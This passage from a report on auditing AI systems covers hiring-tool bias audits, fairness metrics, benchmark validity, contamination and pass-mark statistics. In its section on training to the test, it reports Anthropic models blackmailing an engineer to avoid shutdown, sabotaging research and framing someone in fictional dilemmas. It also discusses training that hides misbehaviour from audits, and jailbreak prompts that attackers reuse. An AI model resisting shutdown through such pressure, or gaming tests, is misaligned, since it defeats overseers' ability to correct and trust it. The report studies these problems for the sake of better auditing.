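| California's SB 53 | As in Illinois | Much the same, without the audit | New legislation; a department can recommend new definitions | As in Illinois, plus any audit duty |
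| New York's RAISE Act | As in Illinois | Asks for a framework "in detail" | New legislation, or rules from a state office | As in California |
| EU code | Independent experts, with the company setting acceptable risk | Detailed on process, few fixed limits | Revision of the code; guidance can come sooner | An outside audit of the company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committee | Detailed on management | Slowly, since ISO reviews standards about every five years | How well a model must behave |
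| NIST framework | US government agency | General outcomes and suggested actions | NIST can revise it without legislation | Required levels of performance |
| Company framework | The developer | From exact limits to "where appropriate" | Within days | Whatever the developer prefers not to promise |
| Grading rubrics | Outside researchers | Detailed indicators, but grades need judgement | Whenever the researchers revise them | Practices the company has not disclosed |

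In California, recommended changes to definitions take effect only once the legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### The criterion audit and the case for open questions

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe the criterion audit, which uses such requirements. They model it on financial auditing, in which managers prepare accounts under published accounting rules and an outside auditor gathers evidence on whether the accounts follow them. In a criterion audit, an external auditor compares an organisation's evidence with criteria fixed before the work begins, and gives an opinion that other people can rely on. The opinion covers both the algorithms and the organisation's ability to govern them so as to prevent harm.

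Audit criteria can be derived from a law, such as New York City's law on hiring software. Under that law, an auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate in its category. If the software advances 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law does not set a minimum. An audit could therefore satisfy the law even if the software selected women half as often as men. An auditor who wants to give assurance about harm needs further criteria, for instance that a named person reviews the ratios and has the authority to stop using the software.

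The method suits the Illinois audit well. The auditor could break the legal section into separate requirements before 2028, publish the list, and ask every developer for the same kinds of evidence. Companies would know in advance what they had to show, and readers could compare the results. Lam and colleagues warn, though, that financial auditing is a mature industry with safeguards for audit quality, and that AI auditing has only begun to develop such safeguards.

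Advocates of risk audits have a different objection, which is that auditors who work from a fixed list will miss dangers nobody had thought of when the list was written. Mökander and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2023. The GPT-4o update supports their argument, since OpenAI could have passed a perfect audit against its own launch tests and still released the same flattering chatbot.

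Open questions have weaknesses too. An auditor who asks only what could go wrong may overlook the same danger the company did, and readers cannot easily tell a thorough search from a superficial one. A company also cannot prepare for a requirement it doesn't know about, and it may reasonably complain if an auditor invents a standard after seeing the evidence. Under ISAE 3000's test, an open-question audit could be more complete than a criterion audit but would be less reliable.

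The EU code partly solves this problem because one of its fixed requirements is an open-ended search for risks. The auditor can check whether the company looked at incidents involving similar models and followed up what it found, then spend some time searching independently. Any new danger the auditor finds belongs in a separate part of the report, since the company had no chance to meet a requirement that did not yet exist. The following year's criteria can include it. OpenAI did much the same after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, when it began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

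## Turning a principle into a measurable test

Many rules in laws and company frameworks cannot be compared with evidence until someone turns them into tests. Two auditors who accept the rule "do not discriminate" could examine the same software and reach opposite verdicts, because the rule does not define discrimination.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score job applications from 1 to 10 and interviews every applicant who scores at least 7. The table shows how an auditor could turn the rule into a test in seven steps.

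| Step | Entry for the hiring screen |
|---|---|
| 1. State the principle | The screen must not discriminate |
| 2. Define the property | Neither an applicant's sex or race, nor details that go with it but don't matter for the job, lower the chance of an interview |
| 3. Choose observable signs | Groups get interviews at different rates; the same application gets a different score under a different name |
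| 4. Choose a metric for each sign | Ratio of interview rates; net number of interviews lost when only the name changes |
| 5. Specify test cases and settings | All of last year's applications, plus 1,000 made-up pairs; the model version, instructions and cut-off in daily use |
| 6. Write the decision rule | Which results count as a pass, a failure or too little evidence |
| 7. Check validity | Run the test on screens whose faults the auditor already knows |

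The order of the steps matters because an auditor who starts at the fourth will probably choose whatever is easiest to count, and that number then becomes the definition of discrimination by default. One commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* made this objection to the city's plan for auditing hiring software, arguing that bias is too complex to measure with a simple ratio and that an auditor also has to ask whether the scores are valid.

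The fifth step is easy to neglect. If the employer raises the cut-off from 7 to 8, the interview rates can change even though the model gives every applicant the same score as before. The results can also change if the employer hides names from the model or shows it twenty applications at once. The auditor therefore has to write these settings down, or nobody can repeat the test.

### New York City's impact ratio

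New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, requires a yearly bias audit and is the best-known attempt to reduce "do not discriminate" to a calculation. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the metric:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the screen selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This is below 0.8, the customary limit in US employment law under the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 raises a presumption of unequal impact and justifies further investigation, but it does not prove discrimination.

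The ratio does not show how much evidence supports it. If the screen selects 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the ratio is again 0.75. But even if the screen gave every applicant the same 35% chance, a gap of at least ten percentage points would appear about one time in three with 50 applicants in each group, so this result could easily be due to chance. With 500 applicants in each group, a gap that large would appear only about one time in a thousand.

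The city's own worked example has the same problem. Besides the ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, the auditor must calculate ratios for combinations of the two. In one combined group, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women. Their ratio is 0.79, just under the customary limit, but selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The rule allows auditors to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. This avoids raising an alarm over one person's result, but the audit may then contain no ratio for the smallest minorities.

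Combined groups can still reveal disparities that are less visible in broader groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so an auditor would need more data before drawing a conclusion.

For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This rate may not reflect who makes the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so their ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

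The choice of data also affects the result. Auditors must use records of the tool's actual use if there are enough, and several employers may pool their records. Suppose one employer's tool selects 80 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. The other employers in the pool select 800 of 2,000 men and 800 of 2,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the first employer may rely on it because it contributed its data.

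The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms how much the law leaves open. The companies in a pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. The department has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, and the law requires no action if the results look bad. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the auditor has to decide how to interpret the evidence. Of the seven steps, the city specified the metric precisely and the test cases loosely, and it did not specify a decision rule.

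### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job that legally requires a licence. Half of the men and 30% of the women have one. A screen that makes no errors selects the 100 licensed men and the 60 licensed women, so its error rates are zero for both groups. But its impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, well below the customary minimum.

The employer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by also selecting 20 women without a licence, or by turning away 25 men who have one. Either change would make the error rates unequal. No screen can satisfy both definitions here, however good the model is, because the groups differ in the share who are qualified. The employer could try to attract more licensed women, but that would change the applicant pool rather than the screen.

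A screen with a good impact ratio can also make unequal errors. Suppose another screen selects 80 men, all licensed, and picks 80 women at random. Its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but it rejects 20% of the licensed men and, on average, 60% of the licensed women.

Equal error rates are probably the better definition for a job that requires a licence, because the licence gives a clear test of who is qualified. Most jobs have no such test. An employer may have to rely on past managers' ratings, and if those managers underrated women, a screen that agrees with them equally often for both sexes will repeat their prejudice. The impact ratio doesn't require judging who is qualified, so it is useful when nobody trusts the available judgements.

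US law applies the two ideas in sequence. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has an unequal impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer with the licence requirement would have a good defence for a ratio of 0.6, but an employer whose model gave lower scores to people with career gaps might not.

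### Who should choose, and what to write down

Statistics can show that two definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one to prefer. The choice determines whether the hiring screen's mistakes harm qualified men, qualified women or the employer. Legislators should make it, since applicants have no say in how an employer sets up its software. Where the law is silent, a named manager with responsibility for hiring should choose, after hearing from people who represent applicants. The model's developer should not choose, because it has an interest in the definition its product already meets. The auditor should not choose either, because they would then be judging the employer by their own preference.

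The record of the choice can be short, for example: "On 3 March the head of recruitment chose equal error rates, measured against the licence register, as the main criterion. We will also publish the impact ratio. We rejected a minimum ratio of 0.8 because fewer women than men hold the licence, and we accept that women may get fewer interviews as a result. We will review this if their share of licences changes." A reader who disagrees can see what the employer gave up and who decided. The date shows whether the employer chose before or after seeing the results.

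The record should also contain the full wording of any outside definition, because its source may withdraw it. The city based its calculations on guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind the interpretive part of those guidelines, with a final rule projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* reports that the Justice Department had called the agency's approach unconstitutional in June. The federal statute on unequal impact remains in force, and the city's own rule contains its formula. But that rule takes its racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1, an annual federal report that the EEOC also proposes to abolish.

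### Which employers published audits

A criterion also has to specify which systems it covers. Local Law 144 covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. An outsider cannot tell which, because that depends on how the recruiters make their decisions.

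Wright and colleagues studied the effect of this in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Through this search and a follow-up survey, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

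The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the companies that comply but cannot identify those that don't.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, staff at audit firms said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

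The employers had a motive to withhold bad results. The city could fine them at most about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The study cannot prove that this explains the pattern. Its sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University's graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Still, the nine low ratios in 386 are not a reliable estimate of how often hiring software has an unequal impact. Under the 2% rule, auditors had also left out 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

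The problem has persisted. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate. A better scope rule would depend on a fact that outsiders can check. For example, it could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight recruiters say they give it.

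### Trying the test on screens with known faults

It is worth trying the test on a case with a known answer before using it on the employer's screen. Researchers have checked auditors this way by planting hidden objectives in language models. The check is much easier to set up for a hiring test, since a few lines of code can make a screen reject women.

The table shows the results two metrics would give for six such screens. In the name-swap test, the auditor submits each application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and checks whether the versions with women's names get fewer interviews overall. In all but the last two rows, men and women are equally qualified and the screen selects 40% of men.

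| Screen with a known answer | Impact ratio for women | Name-swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 1.0 | No loss |
| Rejects half of the women it would otherwise select | 0.5 | Large loss |
| Rejects one in ten of the women it would otherwise select | 0.9 | Small loss |
| Marks down career breaks, which more of the women have had | 0.75 | No loss |
| Makes no errors, but 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified | 0.6 | No loss |
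| Selects 40% of all applicants at random | About 1.0 | No net loss |

The screen in the third row rejects women because they are women, yet it comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. The name-swap test detects the discrimination: women get 40 fewer interviews than men in 1,000 pairs. The fourth screen passes the name-swap test because the career break stays on the application when the name changes, but the impact ratio flags it. The ratio also flags the fifth screen, wrongly if the employer has chosen equal error rates as its criterion.

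The sixth screen passes both tests even though it is useless, because these metrics measure discrimination and not whether the screen picks good employees. The auditor has to count net losses because a random screen like this one will change its decision in about half of the pairs, but as often in favour of women as against them. A language model whose answers vary from one run to the next will also make some of these random changes.

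### Construct validity

These checks examine the test's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is meant to. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with more than 46,000 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

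For each benchmark, the reviewers identified the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school math word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. A claim about "reasoning" is valid only if the task tests that phenomenon, the metric measures success on the task, and the score supports the claim.

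Many of the links were weak. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% drew all their test cases from easily available data, and another 27% drew some of them that way. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

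Bean and colleagues use mathematics exams to show why easily available data can mislead. Some exams forbid calculators, so their questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. An auditor who took all the test applications from one university's careers office would make a similar mistake, since the screen might treat applicants without degrees differently.

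A test can also measure something it wasn't meant to. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model. If the hiring model must return its score in a particular format, and the program that reads the scores treats a badly formatted answer as a zero, the audit partly measures formatting. Applicants with long or unusual names could get more zeros because of formatting errors, regardless of how the model judges them. Those zeros would still harm the applicants, but the employer would need to fix the program rather than the model.

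Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative cases, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the test's validity. Their figures are less certain than their reported precision implies, because two reviewers coding the same papers agreed only moderately and the sample left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. The findings still matter because most auditors will take their tests from benchmarks like those reviewed, and a passing score on a poorly defined test is weak evidence that a model meets any legal requirement.

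A valid measure should also correlate with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and not with measures of unrelated properties (discriminant validity). If the name-swap results correlate closely with the length of the application, the test is probably measuring how much the model favors long applications. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

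### The EU AI Act as a set of benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) was an early attempt to turn a whole law into measurable tests, as New York City did for one rule. It interpreted the EU's AI Act as a list of technical requirements, chose existing benchmarks for each, and ran them on 12 popular language models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the collection, arranged under the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One of the robustness benchmarks is the BoolQ Contrast Set, in which small edits to a text or question can change the right answer from yes to no.

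None of the 12 models fully complied with the Act as the researchers interpreted it. This was not a legal finding, because the Act sets no minimum score on any benchmark. The researchers acknowledged that companies might show better compliance if they gave regulators information they keep private.

The collection has no technical requirement under human agency, one of the seven requirements. That is understandable, since people's ability to supervise a system depends mostly on the product and the organisation around it, but a regulator who saw only an average of the benchmark scores would not notice the gap. The researchers also found that the benchmarks had critical shortcomings for this purpose and that individual requirements needed deeper tests.

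For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice has since let companies choose their own tests and justify their own limits instead. This avoids writing into law a benchmark that may soon be out of date, but it gives up the main advantage of COMPL-AI, which let anyone run the same tests on two companies' models and compare the results. A regulator could keep some of that advantage by requiring a small common set of tests alongside each company's own.

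### Contamination and saturation

A valid test can lose its value through contamination, which occurs when a model has learned from the test's questions or closely related material and can answer from memory. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them.

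Contamination can also happen without test questions leaking into the training data. If developers try many techniques and keep those that raise the score on a popular benchmark, the techniques they keep will suit that benchmark in particular. Searching the training data for copied questions would not reveal this.

One partial defence is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the test's creators put in every file. Developers can filter any document that contains the string out of their training data, and an auditor can check whether a model can reproduce it. The string does not help when someone copies the questions to another website without it.

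A test is saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Suppose the auditor uses 100 name-swap pairs and every model on the market treats both applications in each pair equally. The models may have stopped discriminating, or the pairs may be too obvious, with names like John and Mary on otherwise identical applications. The auditor can find out by making the signs of sex or race subtler, for instance by changing the applicant's hobbies. The old pairs are still useful as a minimum check, since a model that fails a test all the others pass probably has a serious fault.

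### Training to the test

A company can also improve its result without improving the property being tested. The employer whose screen selected 200 men and 150 women could invite ten more women at random. The ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.8, and the model would be no fairer. The employer could also interview more women and reject them at the next stage. Wright and colleagues cite research going back to the 1970s that found measurements become less reliable the more people use them to make decisions.

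*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example from language models. Anthropic had found that models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its researchers then tried ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

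They first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios structured like those in the test, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the opportunity reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When they used answers in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%.

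An auditor who saw only these figures would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved, because training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that the researchers had kept out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

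The researchers also trained the model on conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. These look quite unlike the test, where the model itself has to act. This training improved the test score as much as the earlier training did, with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and it produced the best overall result on the separate audit. A high score is therefore better evidence if the developer didn't train on material that resembles the test, so an auditor should ask what the model was trained on before interpreting the score.

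The Anthropic researchers were trying to fix a fault, not deceive an auditor. Training on examples of a fault is often sensible, as they say it is for a single known jailbreak, but it becomes a problem when the test samples only part of a much broader range of behavior. The evidence comes from experiments on older Claude models, and the separate audits were automated and may also have missed things. Even so, the same could easily happen if a developer trained a hiring model on thousands of name-swap pairs. The model might learn to ignore names and still mark down applicants who had captained a women's football team.

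### Private questions, advance plans and several measures

Bean and colleagues recommend that auditors keep some test questions private so that a model can't memorise the answers. A private test set would not have exposed the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found, because the training scenarios were similar to the test without being copies of it. A model trained on thousands of similar cases can do well on private questions of the same kind, so the auditor needs a different kind to learn whether the improvement is general.

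Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair, and a company that fails cannot easily contest the result. An auditor who sends the questions through the developer's service may reveal them to the developer on first use. Auditors can reduce these problems by publishing a sample of the questions, letting a second auditor inspect the rest, and retiring questions after a few audits.

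In preregistration, the auditor writes down the metric, the data, the exclusions and the decision rule before seeing any results, and deposits the plan with someone else. This guards against choosing the analysis by its results, which secrecy does not. Local Law 144 lets an audit cover only part of the tool's historical data, as long as it explains why. An employer that can choose between three time periods, two cut-offs and two ways of handling applicants of unknown sex has 12 chances to find a good ratio, but only one if the plan is already on file.

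The plan must be written before anyone calculates the ratio, but this is hard to prove when the employer already has the data. An independent auditor can help by finalizing the plan before requesting the files. A plan cannot improve a bad metric. An auditor may also discover midway through that half the records are missing, and should then change the plan and publish the original with the reason for the change.

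Using several measures of one property seems the most valuable of the three, provided the measures fail in different ways. The name-swap test and the impact ratio each caught a faulty screen that the other missed. A second set of name-swap pairs would have added little. More measures also produce more false alarms. If an auditor uses 14 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about half of all audits of a faultless screen will produce at least one. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether a screen with one bad result fails the audit or only gets a closer look.

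At least one of the measures should stay out of the developer's reach, as the separate audits did at Anthropic. This is difficult to keep up because a developer whose model fails needs enough detail to fix the fault, and more detail makes it easier to train a model on similar cases. For the hiring screen, the auditor could give the developer all the failed name-swap pairs, then test the repaired model with applications that suggest the applicant's sex in some other way.

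## Setting pass marks and deciding how much evidence is enough

The auditor of the hiring screen still has to write the decision rule, which turns a measurement into a verdict. The rule needs a pass mark, such as a minimum impact ratio, and a minimum amount of evidence, such as the number of applications the auditor must test before passing the screen. A poor choice of either can reverse the verdict even if the test is valid.

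### Five kinds of pass mark

| Pass mark | Example | What the auditor needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | At most 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe | A reason for the number and a stable set of questions | Easier questions turn a failure into a pass |
| Human baseline | The chatbot errs no more often than nurses do | People who do the same task under the same conditions | The baseline changes with the people and the questions |
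| Comparison with existing models or tools | The model helps an attacker no more than a search engine does | A reference with a fixed date | The reference gets more dangerous, and the limit rises with it |
| Estimated risk | Less than one serious injury a year | Estimates of use, failure rate and harm per failure | Errors in the estimates multiply |
| Capability that triggers safeguards | The model can help a novice make a biological weapon | Strong elicitation and safeguards that are ready in time | A weak test misses the ability, or the company rewrites the trigger |

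A human baseline can change a lot depending on which questions are included. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected one while building a benchmark of questions that people find easy. Four people answered each of 315 draft questions without tools, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that had faults. On the remaining 136 questions, 90.8% of the same people's answers were right. A model that scored 85% on both sets would be above the human baseline only on the first.

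When a model is compared with existing tools, the date of those tools matters most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what to compare against. Without a fixed date, a company could compare its new model with a rival's latest one and conclude that it adds little danger. Every company could pass such a test while the total danger grew. Anthropic may still argue this way, but it must also describe the absolute risk. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

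An estimate of risk comes closest to what people care about, but it is usually the least certain. Suppose people use a service ten million times a day, one use in 100,000 goes wrong, and one failure in 1,000 injures somebody, which makes one injury every ten days. If each of the last two figures could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from ten injuries a day to one in nearly three years. A pass mark of one injury a month falls inside that range, so the auditor could not tell whether the service passes.

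Capability triggers avoid this calculation, because the company only has to find out what the model can do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. An auditor could have checked that promise fairly easily, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company has more reason to change a trigger before it applies when complying would do more harm to its business.

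### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The current policy keeps a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and the threshold's wording decided when Anthropic met it. There are two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has these conditions:

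- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. It compares the rate both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and with the fastest pace it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
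- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. A team that became twice as productive might fall far short of doubling the rate of progress.

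Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its public risk report of August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

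The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a slightly different policy would have given a different result. Anthropic could have kept waiting for more data in November if the threshold had counted only an observed doubling, and its private report would have met the threshold in August if a plausible doubling had been enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside METR's evidence and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

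The choice of measure leaves even more room for disagreement. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Counting expectations is sensible for a danger like this one. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over, and a company that waits for proof will add its safeguards late. But outsiders can't examine an expectation the way they can examine an observation. Anthropic's filing does not name the future models, the speed-up it expects from them or the date. An auditor could ask the company for a written forecast with all three, keep a copy, and compare it with what happens. Over several years, this would show whether the company's expectations deserve trust, though not whether the November verdict was right at the time.

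The wording also affects whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. The policy requires one for any heavily redacted risk report that covers "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross this threshold. Because the company met the threshold based on models it has not yet built, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic would do better to clarify this in the policy before the next report is due.

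### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model produces no harmful answer in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

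*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass a 300-trial test 99.7% of the time, but with ten million uses a day it would fail about 100 times daily. To rule out that rate, the auditor needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The same reasoning weakens the verdict on the hospital's chatbot, which passed in January with three unsafe answers in 500. The measured rate of 0.6% is below the 1% limit, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1.5%. If the hospital wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was no more than 1%, it could accept only one unsafe answer in 500. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.6% would then fail about four times in five, even though it meets the limit. With 4,000 questions, the hospital could accept up to 29 unsafe answers, and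 the same chatbot would pass about 87% of the time. A strict confidence requirement can therefore fail many good products unless the auditor also runs a larger test.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 clean trials were 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike. The auditor then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 10%. In practice the wordings will agree some of the time, so the correct limit lies between the two. Auditors can estimate it by checking how often the versions of one question get different results.

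The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the test questions resemble those the model will receive in use. The auditor can sample real questions from ordinary users, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so the limit describes accidents much better than attacks. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds it can use it every day and post it online for others. A patient attacker can also use an unreliable method, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries.

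### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Few auditors can run 300,000 trials for every danger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest chances.

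The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

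Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the query at the top 1% mark gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, and the query at the top 0.1% mark does so one time in 1,000. Extending the line on the score's scale gives a rate of about one in 180 for the worst query in 10,000, and about one in 50 for the worst in 100,000. The auditor can then warn the developer that somebody will probably find a query that gets a harmful answer when repeated a few dozen times, even if the auditor has not seen such an answer.

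Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using queries that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they make a model look safer than it is.

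Because a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%. The method is therefore better for deciding what to investigate further than for certifying that a rate is below a limit. Most of the experiments also measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but may differ from the chance that it would give useful instructions. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers learn from their failures and the simulated ones did not. Still, a forecast from the highest-risk queries is more informative than just a report of no failures in 1,000 trials.

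### Right on average or right every time

A pass mark can apply to a model's average result or to its consistency. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, measured both on 544 simple questions about such things as counting mugs in a picture or following a rule about letters. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times and used the results to calculate two figures:

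- **Single-try accuracy:** the chance that one answer to one question is right.
- **Family consistency:** the chance that all 16 answers are right when the model answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

The second figure is strict. If a model gets one question wrong once in six tries, four answers drawn from those six will all be right only a third of the time, so the score for the whole family is at most a third.

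The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on family consistency (range 80.5% to 92.4%). With a pass mark of 95%, all five would pass on the first measure, but none of the 18 models would pass on the second.

The errors are not spread evenly. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The best models manage this much more often, so most of their mistakes must fall in a few families that they often get wrong. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. A company whose product reads no images may therefore have less to worry about than the overall figure suggests, while one whose product reads charts or labels may have more.

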